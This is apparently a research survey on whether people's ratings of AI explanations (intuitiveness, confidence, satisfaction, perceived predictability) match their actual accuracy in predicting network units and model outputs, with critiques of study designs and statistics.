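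Borowski and colleagues had people rate three units on the slider, which is too few to detect a realistic relation between ratings and accuracy, even if they had measured accuracy on the same units. Any three points lie close to a straight line fairly often by chance, so only a correlation above about .997 would reach p = .05. Comparing the order of the units does not help either, because three units have only six possible orders, and the ratings would match the order of the accuracy scores one time in six by chance.

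Reliability also falls when the task is too easy. If people get nearly every unit right, the true accuracies are close together, and there is little variation for the ratings to predict. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes this problem in a computer simulation of the image-choice task, where accuracy was often at its maximum and so distinguished poorly between features. A task that is too hard also leaves the accuracies close together. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones for two networks, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell close to 50%.

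Gains are usually noisier than scores because each gain combines the random error of two measurements. Suppose accuracy with and without an explanation both have a reliability of .8, have equal variance and correlate at .6 across units. The difference between them then has a reliability of only $(.8 - .6)/(1 - .6) = .5$. This could explain part of the contrast in the study by Truss and colleagues, but probably not all of it. Noise of that size would have reduced a correlation of .32 to about .25, not to −.01. With 128 people, the 95% confidence interval around −.01 is about −.18 to +.16, so a weak relation between helpfulness and gain remains possible.

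Researchers can estimate the reliabilities from the data instead of assuming them. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares people's ratings of images with networks' predictions of those ratings, describes a common method. It splits the raters into two groups at random, averages each group's rating of every image, and correlates the two sets of averages. After many such splits, a correction accounts for each group having only half the raters. For example, if the halves correlate at .5, the reliability of the full set is $2 \times .5/(1 + .5) \approx .67$. The same calculation works for accuracy scores.

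Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_{\text{ratings}} \times R_{\text{accuracy}}}$ gives an estimate of the true correlation. It's best to report both the observed and corrected correlations, since the division also enlarges the uncertainty, and a correlation based on only three units is still weak evidence after the correction. With small samples, the estimate can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

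### What an adequate study contains

The same people should rate the explanation of a unit and predict that unit's responses. If one group rates and another predicts, researchers can still test whether better-rated units are easier to predict, but not whether people who give higher ratings predict better, or whether a person is right more often on the trials they rate higher. Researchers could run this weaker design now by collecting only ratings, because Zimmermann and colleagues have published the images and answers from their 2023 study, in which 30 people answered for each unit. The new ratings would need to be of the same explanations.

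**The study needs many units that vary widely in difficulty.** The calculations above suggest 60 to 100 units with 30 answers each, and more if the true correlation is weaker than .5. Zimmermann and colleagues used 84 units per network and 30 answers per unit, but they chose those numbers to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy between networks. To avoid testing only easy units, researchers could first sort candidates using the automatic score from *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which correlates well with existing human measurements. They should then sample units from the whole range, because choosing only the easiest and the hardest would make the correlation look stronger than it is among ordinary units.

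The study should also include more than one level of task difficulty. In the 2023 study, the units that people predicted best with extreme photographs were not necessarily the ones they predicted best with less extreme photographs. Ratings might therefore track accuracy on the easy version of the task but not on a harder one.

Other participants should answer the same questions without seeing any explanation. Researchers should use their answers to calculate a separate baseline for each unit, because some units are easier to guess than others.

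Some participants should get a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. For text, this could be a fluent paragraph that restates the prediction. For images, researchers could show feature visualizations and natural exemplars that both come from a single unit other than the one being explained. The two sets would fit each other well, so people might rate them as highly intuitive, although neither would help with the unit in question.

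Without this condition, it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the content of an explanation or to its presence. Truss and colleagues compared charts with and without text, and all their texts had the same polished six-part structure. One text also included the result of an earlier study in which heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The gain in perceived understanding remained when Truss and colleagues left out the three charts whose texts contained performance figures of this kind, but it could still have come partly from the fluent style that all the texts shared.

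Participants should rate each explanation before they find out whether any of their answers about that unit were correct. People who learn that they got nine out of ten right may call the explanation intuitive because of that result, and their ratings would then follow performance without having predicted it. Rating an explanation may also lead people to study the images more carefully than they otherwise would. Researchers can check this by having a randomly chosen group skip the ratings and comparing that group's accuracy with everyone else's.

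**An analysis with effects for each person and each item.** Answers from one person are not independent of each other, because some people are better at the task, and neither are answers about one unit, because some units are easier. For a single explanation method, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \bar{x}_i + \beta_2 \bar{x}_j + \beta_3 (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j) + a_i + d_j.$$

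Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ answers correctly about unit $j$, and the left side converts it to a scale without upper or lower limits. The person's rating of that unit is $x_{ij}$, their average rating of all units is $\bar{x}_i$, and the unit's average rating from all people is $\bar{x}_j$. The terms $a_i$ and $d_j$ account for the person's skill and the unit's difficulty that the ratings don't explain.

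Each ratings term corresponds to a different claim. $\beta_1$ is positive if people who give higher ratings on average are more accurate, and $\beta_2$ is positive if units with higher average ratings are easier to predict. $\beta_3$ is positive if people do better on units that they rate higher than their own average and the unit's average would predict. This last condition is a stricter version of the claim about trials, and Ana's results in the first table would not meet it. To study gains instead of scores, researchers can add the answers from the condition without explanations and test whether an explanation raises accuracy more for units with higher ratings. The claim about methods needs a separate comparison across many methods.

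Leaving out such effects makes results look more certain than they are. Truss and colleagues modelled a general level for each person but assumed that the texts helped everyone equally. When they let the benefit vary from person to person, the estimated gain in understanding stayed at 0.35 points, but its standard error grew by about 60%. The benefit varied a lot, with about 56% of participants reporting more understanding with the texts, 19% reporting no change and 26% reporting less.

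Such a study would be affordable. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues paid crowd workers $2.79 for a session with 40 real trials. A study with 100 units, 30 answers per unit and three conditions (real, placebic and no explanation) needs 9,000 answers, or 225 such sessions. At that rate, worker payments would total about $630, excluding platform fees, rejected responses and the extra time needed to collect ratings.

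## Do intuitive feature visualizations help people predict a network's units?

People predict how a network's units respond better with feature visualizations than without them, at least when the task is easy. It is much less clear whether visualizations that look more intuitive help more. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues measured intuitiveness and prediction in the same sessions, but on different units. Later researchers repeated the prediction task, made it harder and extended it to newer networks, but they asked people how confident they were rather than how intuitive they found the images.

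### The image-choice task

In this task, participants decide which of two new photographs activates a unit strongly. In Experiment I, the two photographs appeared in the middle of the screen, with nine strongly activating reference images on one side and nine weakly activating ones on the other. Participants clicked 1, 2 or 3 beside the photograph they chose to show how confident they were. The computer then marked the correct photograph with a green box.

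Participants had no time limit, but the computer recorded how long each answer took. Ten participants answered questions about the same 45 units with synthetic reference images, with natural ones and with none. They saw different photographs each time, so remembering an earlier answer did not help. As an attention check, one of the two choices in some trials was an exact copy of a reference image. Participants answered only 2 of these 180 trials incorrectly.

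In Experiment I by Borowski and colleagues, participants chose correctly on 82 ± 4% of trials with feature visualizations and 92 ± 2% with natural exemplars (margins are two standard errors). In Experiment II, the researchers varied the number of reference images, and 23 people answered questions about 80 units. The table also includes a 2021 online repeat of Experiment I.

| Experiment | Feature visualizations | Natural exemplars | No reference images |
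|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, 18 reference images | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Experiment II, 18 reference images | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Experiment II, one reference image | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Online repeat of Experiment I | 65% | 84% | not tested |

Natural exemplars gave the best results in every row, though by varying amounts. Experts and lay people did about equally well (p = .44), so familiarity with neural networks gave no clear advantage.

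Natural exemplars also made the task feel easier. On correct answers, participants in Experiment I were very confident much more often with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations, and they answered about 3.7 seconds sooner on average. In interviews, a few participants called the synthetic images exhausting. However, the difference in confidence may partly reflect the feedback participants received. Each block of trials used one type of reference image, so participants could notice that they were getting more answers right with natural exemplars and become more confident.

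### Neutral ratings, accurate predictions

On the slider, the same participants gave feature visualizations an average rating close to neutral, even though the images helped them reach 82% accuracy. A neutral rating does not imply any particular accuracy, so it would be a mistake to conclude from lukewarm ratings that people cannot use the images.

Borowski and colleagues do not show whether intuitiveness ratings track performance, because people rated neither the units in the main task nor any natural exemplars. Their paper does not report a correlation between ratings and accuracy, and their project page summarizing the study leaves out the ratings.

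Later work does not fill the gap. Zimmermann and colleagues used the three rated units for practice trials in the online repeat, but they do not report how accurately people answered those trials. The dataset they released in 2023 contains confidence ratings and response times, but no intuitiveness ratings.

Borowski and colleagues published their data, so it may be possible to compare each participant's ratings with their accuracy. Even with all 33 participants, though, this comparison would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation were about .47 or higher.

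Borowski and colleagues looked through the images for all 45 units in Experiment I to find out why some were easy and others hard. To them, the easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, such as dogs' heads as opposed to human ones. The reference images for hard units were often very varied, or shared something that matched no ordinary human concept. So far, impressions and accuracy seem to agree.

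One exception was an early-layer unit that seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Surprisingly, this was clear in the photographs but not in the feature visualizations, yet seven of the ten participants chose correctly with the feature visualizations and eight with the photographs. More generally, Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and that they do not know how participants did it.

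Luck probably explains some of these answers. Suppose people either know the answer or guess. To reach 82% accuracy, they must know the answer on 64% of trials and guess correctly on half of the remaining 36%. More than one in five of their correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and nobody looking at the images afterwards could find a reason for them.

Participants could also answer by elimination. Some said the choice was trivial if they could identify the weakly activating photograph. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well this strategy works. They took image-choice trials for two networks from the 2023 study and kept the weakly activating reference images, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to.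 If people needed to understand what activates the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

Elimination therefore accounts for part of people's accuracy, and for more of it in some networks than in others. In the 2023 study, people were slightly more accurate on ResNet-50 (83%) than on ViT-B/32 (80%), but they exceeded the new baseline by more on ViT-B/32 (about 27 points) than on ResNet-50 (about 23). Elimination cannot explain all of the benefit of feature visualizations, because people in Experiment II still reached about 65% accuracy when they saw one strongly activating synthetic image and no weakly activating ones.

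### Units that experts had picked as interpretable

Researchers judge intuitiveness when they choose which feature visualizations to publish, so comparing hand-picked units with random ones is a second way to test whether intuitive units are easier to predict. Experiment I used 36 randomly chosen units and nine hand-picked ones. Olah and colleagues had displayed most of the nine as particularly interpretable in 2017, and Borowski and colleagues chose the rest.

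Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for feature visualizations (p = .18) or natural exemplars (p = .59) alone. It was significant when Borowski and colleagues analysed both types of image together (p = .035). They conclude that hand-picking has at most a small effect.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For each type of image, participants answered only nine questions each about hand-picked units, so a single answer changed a participant's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Accuracy with natural exemplars was already so high that there was little room for improvement. The combined analysis uses twice as much data, which may be why it found a difference that the separate tests did not.

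Hand-picking also cannot explain why accuracy with feature visualizations was 82% in Experiment I but 72% in Experiment II, where all the units were random. If people had been right 72% of the time on Experiment I's 36 random units, they would have needed over 120% accuracy on the hand-picked ones to average 82%.

Experts picked some units because their visualizations looked interpretable, but people could predict these units only a little better than units picked at random. Borowski and colleagues treat the small effect as reassuring, because it suggests that the attractive examples in publications are not much easier to understand than ordinary units. It also suggests that how interpretable a visualization looks is a weak guide to how well people can predict the unit.

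### Choosing between two copies of one photograph

Natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage in the image-choice task, because the two images people choose between are also photographs. If the reference images are nine photographs of dogs, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, eyes or snouts. Borowski and colleagues reply that people need to understand how units behave on natural images, so testing people on natural images is fair.

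The patch-covering task that Zimmermann and colleagues designed in 2021 makes this shortcut much less useful. Both choices are copies of the same photograph, so they resemble the reference images about equally. A square patch covers 16% of each copy, placed where it lowers the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants therefore need to know which part of the photograph activates the unit.

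If feature visualizations isolate what causes a unit's activation, as Olah and colleagues argue, they should do especially well here.

Zimmermann and colleagues assigned 323 crowdworkers to five groups and kept recruiting until 50 people in each had passed the quality checks. Each person answered 18 main trials, either with one type of reference image or with none. People who saw feature visualizations reached 67% accuracy (68% in the paper's abstract). Accuracy was about the same, between 66% and 67%, with natural exemplars, with a mixture of natural and synthetic images, and with natural exemplars blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The group without reference images reached 60%.

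People were significantly more accurate with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but feature visualizations were not significantly better than the other three. Careless answers from the crowdworkers are unlikely to explain this, because the two lead researchers, who designed the test, scored only 1 to 6 points higher when they took it themselves.

Two simple rules that use no information about the unit did almost as well as the reference images. Choosing the copy in which the square covers less of the main object was about 63% accurate, and so was choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area. The reference images therefore improved accuracy by at most about four percentage points over either rule.

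People who saw feature visualizations agreed relatively little about which copy to choose, perhaps because they were less used to such images and picked up different cues from them. The slider ratings also varied widely, possibly for the same reason.

The ten-point lead that natural exemplars had in the lab disappeared in the patch-covering task. If people had rated both kinds of image and found the natural exemplars more intuitive, their ratings would have matched the ranking of the two methods in the image-choice task but not in the patch-covering task. Whether ratings track performance can therefore depend on the task, even when the explanations and the network are the same.

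### What confidence adds

Researchers have collected far more data on confidence than on intuitiveness. The two are not the same, but confidence also reflects how clear the images seem to people. In the online repeat of Experiment I, 130 crowdworkers used feature visualizations and another 130 used natural exemplars. Those with feature visualizations seemed more confident than the lab participants and answered faster, but they were right 65% of the time, compared with 82% in the lab.

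The crowdworkers felt more certain than the lab participants but were less accurate. Their greater confidence may partly reflect differences between the two experiments. Each crowdworker saw only one type of reference image, whereas the lab participants saw both, and synthetic images may seem more confusing to someone who has just used photographs. The lab participants also completed 45 main trials with each type of image, compared with nine for the crowdworkers, so they had more time to learn how hard the task was.

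In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that, within a given network, people's more confident answers were right more often for almost all nine networks tested with natural exemplars, but for at most two of the seven tested with feature visualizations.

Someone using natural exemplars can therefore give more weight to the units they feel sure about. With feature visualizations, doing so would mostly not improve their accuracy. This matters because researchers often look through many feature visualizations and write about the ones they think they understand.

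Accuracy also depended heavily on how extreme the two photographs were. In the slightly harder version of the task, accuracy fell close to chance with feature visualizations and dropped sharply with natural exemplars too, even though the strongly activating photograph still came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's range. A person may know what activates a unit most strongly and still be unable to predict how it will respond to more ordinary images.

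A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist the tiny pixel changes that can fool ordinary networks provides some evidence that clearer images can be more useful. Researchers expected feature visualizations of such networks to be less noisy and more coherent. Using feature visualizations, people predicted this network's units significantly better than the ordinary ResNet-50's units, though they still did much better with natural exemplars. Nobody asked the participants how intuitive the images were, so the link between coherence and accuracy depends on the researchers' expectation that people would find the images more coherent.

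### Confident descriptions of newer networks

All the experiments above test single units, some of which respond to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and cars. To get around this problem, many researchers now use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small additional network that learns to rewrite a large network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, even if the large network spreads that concept over many units.

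Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained on very large collections of images for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text.

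For each feature, participants saw a feature visualization and nine natural exemplars, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

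Colin and colleagues kept confidence separate from three other measures:

- *Localizability* is a score for the click. A score of 50 means that the feature was only as active there as on average across the photograph, and 100 means that the person clicked on the peak.
- *Plausibility* is how well a description matches the most active parts of the nine natural exemplars, according to a version of CLIP that compares text with images. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19.
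- *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

A feature is probably ambiguous if people disagree about it and have little confidence in their descriptions. If they are confident but their descriptions fit the images badly, they have probably misinterpreted the feature, and researchers can't detect this from confidence ratings alone.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
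|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 ranked last on localizability and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They add that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

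This conclusion depends heavily on one network. Across all six, the rank correlation between confidence and localizability is only about .09. Without DINOv2, it rises to .90, because the other five networks rank in nearly the same order on both measures. The networks also differ little in confidence, by at most 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The study provides one clear example of misplaced confidence, but six networks are too few to show how common such cases are.

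Confidence was somewhat more informative about individual features. Colin and colleagues report rank correlations of .34 between confidence and plausibility and .30 between confidence and agreement. They do not say exactly how they calculated these, but they probably compared features rather than networks, because the six networks' scores in the table give correlations of about .26 and −.20. If so, people's descriptions tended to be slightly better when they felt surer of them, with many exceptions.

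A description with high plausibility can still be wrong, because the score compares it with pictures, not with the network. For example, "a dog's head" would match most of the natural exemplars for the GoogLeNet unit that responds to fur, so it could score well. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in, since there is no reliable way to check a sentence against a feature of these networks.

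The clicking task is closer to a test with a right answer. Clicks are scored against a heatmap, which the researchers made by covering random parts of the photograph and measuring how the feature's activation changed. When they scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. DINOv2 moved up one place, to fifth, so its rank still contrasted with its high confidence.

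Participants always saw the feature visualization together with the photographs and heatmaps, so their results cannot show how much the visualization itself helped. The heatmaps also marked the relevant part of each photograph, which neither type of reference image did in the earlier experiments. Participants might have clicked just as accurately without the feature visualization.

In the study, localizability was higher in networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (a rank correlation of .91) and in networks that group objects into broad categories much as people do (.84). It was not clearly related to how well a network matched people's judgments of fine visual similarity. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same contrast between broad and fine similarity, but the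 two papers share three authors and use similar methods, so the second is not independent confirmation. Some of these correlations could also be due to chance, because there were only six networks and many properties to compare. If the link with broad categories is real, people predict features best when a network groups objects roughly as they do, and they would probably find those features intuitive as well.

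## Do ratings predict how well people anticipate a model's outputs?

The experiments on single units mostly recorded how confident people were in their own answers. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested explanations of whole networks' outputs and asked participants to rate the explanations. In part of the study, participants rated an explanation and used it to predict the model's output in the same round, so each rating can be compared with whether the prediction was correct. Higher ratings did not clearly go with more correct predictions, but the study was too small to rule out a useful relation.

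### Five explanations of one prediction

The study used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers call such records tabular data because each person is a row in a table.

A single review is enough to compare the five explanation methods. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the methods explained this as follows:

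- LIME listed five words with their weights. All the weights were tiny (below 0.04), while the starting value before counting any words was 0.91.
- Anchor looks for a rule under which the network almost always gives the same output. Here the rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet".
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the classification flips. It ended at "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events".
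- Prototype is a network in its own right, which classifies an input by finding the most similar stored example and shows that example to the user. Here it was a review that praised a first-time director.
- Composite combined the other four in one display.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants had to predict how the network would classify an altered review, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it classified as negative. Only 7 of 13 participants got it right after seeing an explanation, and no explanation method improved on the accuracy participants had reached without an explanation. Anchor's rule no longer applied because the altered review didn't contain the word "bittersweet". A participant could reasonably have felt that Anchor showed why the network classified the original review as positive and still have been unable to predict how it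 would classify the new one.

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with a new method and dataset. After exclusions, the study had 39 user tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 from forward simulation and 1,063 from counterfactual simulation. Each of the ten combinations of method and dataset had only about four tests.

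Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs on text and 71% on tabular data. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with explanations, and their ratings, from 1 to 7, of whether the explanations showed the system's reasons. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Rating, text | Gain, text | Rating, tabular | Gain, tabular | Gain, forward | Gain, counterfactual |
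|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +0.99 | 5.36 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.71 | 4.99 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.68 | 4.20 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.93 | 4.61 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.80 | 5.10 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the gains in bold were statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = .032). Even these could be due to chance, because the table contains 20 gains, and about one would be expected to reach p < .05 even if no method helped.

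Hase and Bansal had expected the four methods in Composite to complement each other. Participants rated Composite second-highest on both kinds of data, but its gains were 3.8 points on text (p = .49) and 0.3 points on tabular data (p = .95). It did better in counterfactual simulation, where the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from about −2 to +17 points, so it may have helped considerably there.

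In forward simulation, participants had to predict from memory, and some said it was hard to retain what they had learned. Composite shows four explanations at once, which gives people more reasons to look at but also more to remember. This could explain why participants rated it highly even though it didn't improve their predictions in that test.

Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data and the largest gain in counterfactual simulation. Across the five methods, however, the averages in the table give a positive correlation between ratings and gains, about .50 on text and .54 on tabular data. With only five methods, a correlation would have to exceed .88 to be statistically significant, so these figures are weak evidence that better-rated methods help more.

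### Ratings and right answers on the same question

Hase and Bansal also tested whether individual ratings predicted whether individual answers were right. They used the second round of the counterfactual test, in which people rated the explanation of an original input and predicted the model's output for an altered version of it. They used logistic regression, a standard model for right-or-wrong outcomes, to estimate how the chance of a right answer changed with the rating.

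Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings of explanations predict whether people correctly anticipate a model's outputs. For text data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 640 responses). For tabular data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3 (515 responses). Both intervals contain zero, but Hase and Bansal note that this does not rule out an association.

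These intervals look narrow only because they cover a single step on the rating scale. At their upper ends, people who rated an explanation 6 would be roughly 20 points more accurate than people who rated one 2. That difference is almost twice the gain from LIME on tabular data and large enough to matter when choosing between explanations. At the lower ends, people who gave the higher rating would be about 11 points less accurate.

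Each interval is centered slightly above +1 point per step, so the best single guess is a weak positive relation. Combining the two datasets gives an interval of about −1.6 to +4.1 points per step, if we ignore that some students took part in both. Narrowing either dataset's interval to ±1 point would take roughly 16 times as many responses.

Differences in how people use the rating scale could have hidden a relation, so Hase and Bansal repeated the analysis on text after adjusting each person's ratings for their own average and spread. A rating one standard deviation above a person's average was then associated with a change of −3.9 to +12.2 points. This analysis is a closer test of whether people are right more often on the trials they rate higher, and its result does even less to rule out a useful relation.

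All these analyses compared ratings with people's accuracy when they had the explanation, not with how much the explanation improved their accuracy, so even a clear relation would not have shown that the highly rated explanations had helped.

One result does count in favour of the ratings, which were not supposed to depend on whether the model was right. They were somewhat lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones (4.12 against 4.44 on text, and 4.64 against 5.09 on tabular data), but the differences were not significant, so participants were apparently not just rating whether they agreed with the model.

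### Explanations that people liked more

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have reversed the output, such as "if you had asked for a smaller loan, the bank would have approved it". This is different from the counterfactual simulation task. Two studies of counterfactual explanations measured both accuracy and self-reports.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, told 127 people about an app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app was presented as an AI system but used a standard formula with five inputs, including weight and units of alcohol. In training, participants judged 40 cases and saw the right answer to each. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read causal explanations,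 such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group read only the outcome, "John is over the limit". Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) used the same two phases with 207 participants and a model that predicted people's income. The model was a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees and is not a neural network. One group of participants read a separate counterfactual for each person whose income was predicted, so the explanations might name 50 working hours a week for Tom and 62 for Mary. A second group read explanations that reused one target, such as 50 hours, for five similar people. A third group read the same explanations as the second, plus a hint that each person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

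Both studies ended with questionnaires on satisfaction and trust, each scored from 8 to 40. The accuracies cover both phases of the alcohol study but only the second phase of the income study.

| Study and explanation | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol: counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Alcohol: causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Alcohol: outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
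| Income: separate counterfactuals | 81.6% | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| Income: shared counterfactuals | 83.9% | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Income: shared, with hint | 83.2% | 28.5 | 25.9 |

In the alcohol study, counterfactual explanations came first on every measure. People were significantly more satisfied with them than with causal explanations (p = .002) and trusted the system more (p < .001), but the 2.2-point difference in accuracy was not significant (p = .245). Someone who saw only the questionnaire results would have concluded that counterfactual explanations were much better.

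The control group rated statements that explained nothing, so its ratings give a rough zero point, which self-reports usually lack. Its satisfaction was 3 points higher than the causal group's, although the causal group was slightly more accurate. Neither difference was significant, but ratings would still have been a poor way to find out whether causal explanations were better than none.

The income study is harder to interpret because Warren and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the three groups on any measure. The group given shared counterfactuals without the hint had the highest accuracy and the lowest satisfaction. Warren and colleagues also report significant trends, with scores rising from separate counterfactuals to shared ones to shared ones with the hint. But average accuracy and satisfaction did not rise in that order, so the trends are weak evidence that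 self-reports and accuracy moved together.

The result for satisfaction may also contain an error. The paper reports the same test result for satisfaction as for confidence (F = 1.424, p = .243), but the published averages and spreads for satisfaction give F of about 2.9 and p of about .06. If the reported result is wrong, adding one sentence about similar people may have made participants more satisfied without making them more accurate.

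Participants in the income study also had little room to improve. They were right about 80% of the time in the training phase, and the study used only cases the model had classified correctly. A participant could therefore do well by guessing a person's real income and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal removed this shortcut by balancing their test.

Both studies compared groups and measured satisfaction and trust only once per person. They can show whether the method people liked more also made their predictions more accurate, but not whether people predicted better from the individual explanations they liked.

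*InterroLang* (2023) describes a system that answers questions about a language model's predictions in a dialogue, and its evaluation rated explanations at a finer level. Participants saw an input and then a series of explanations in random order. After each one, they could either guess the model's prediction or ask for the next explanation. Once they had guessed, they marked every explanation as helpful, not helpful or unused, which gave each type of explanation a score:

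$$\text{Helpfulness Ratio} = \frac{\text{times marked helpful}}{\text{times marked helpful} + \text{times marked not helpful}}.$$

The evaluation also recorded simulation accuracy, the share of correct guesses, for each type of explanation alone and in combination with others. Readers can therefore check whether the explanations that people called helpful led to correct guesses. But only six people took part, four of them authors of the paper, and with nine inputs each they could have made at most 54 guesses. Participants also chose when to stop reading, so they used explanations late in the series mainly on inputs they found difficult. Such an explanation could have a low accuracy score even if it was as helpful as the rest.

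### Asking people directly whether they can predict the system

Satisfaction and trust ratings may be poor guides to how accurately people predict a model's outputs because they don't measure prediction. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) therefore developed a questionnaire about prediction in *Perceived System Predictability*. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior".

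To validate the questionnaire, the researchers showed 200 people examples from a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. These differences accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, so the scores do depend on how predictable a system is. Answers to the six statements were also highly consistent with one another (a reliability of .96).

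A second study, with another 200 people, compared questionnaire ratings with participants' predictions of a system's output. The system classified restaurant reviews by adding up positive and negative scores for individual words. Schuff, Adel and Vu chose it over a neural network because the word scores are the system's real reasons, so explanations based on them can't be inaccurate. Participants studied 20 examples, including odd ones such as "Average food at best", which the system classified as positive. They then predicted its output for new sentences and finally filled in the questionnaires.

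Scores on the new questionnaire, which measures how well people feel they can predict the system, were significantly related to how well they had predicted it. The relation was nonlinear, so the same increase in score did not always go with the same increase in accuracy. People who trusted the system more tended to predict it worse. An older questionnaire, which also covers transparency and understandability, showed no significant relation with accuracy, although its scores correlated at .86 with those from the new one. Two measures that correlate this strongly probably track accuracy about equally well, so the new questionnaire's advantage needs confirmation.

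The comparisons between versions of the system were less encouraging. Explanations (heatmaps or bar charts of the word scores) changed how predictable people thought the system was, but not how accurately they predicted its outputs. Random noise in the word scores made people's predictions worse, but they did not find the system less predictable. One reason may be that only two of the example sentences appeared twice, so participants had few chances to notice inconsistent outputs.

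The questionnaire therefore gave some information about which people predicted better, but it would have misled a researcher who used it to choose between explanations or to detect an erratic system. With only 25 participants per version, the study could detect large differences in accuracy between two versions but not moderate ones, so it may have missed a small effect of explanations on accuracy.

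Researchers have also used counterfactual simulation to test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a 2025 extension of this work, in which explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge. If people found the explanations for both kinds of task equally convincing, their ratings would not reflect that difference. Many newer studies replace the human participants with other language models, so they have no human impressions to compare.

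### The "established positive correlation"

Some researchers nevertheless treat the link between prediction and perceived usefulness as settled. Sun's University of Copenhagen PhD thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), refers to an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. The sentence comes from a paper reprinted in the thesis, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which appeared at a conference in 2025.

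Sun and colleagues trained one network to predict another's outputs, with and without explanations, and used the improvement to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. They think a network can stand in for people here because of the correlation.

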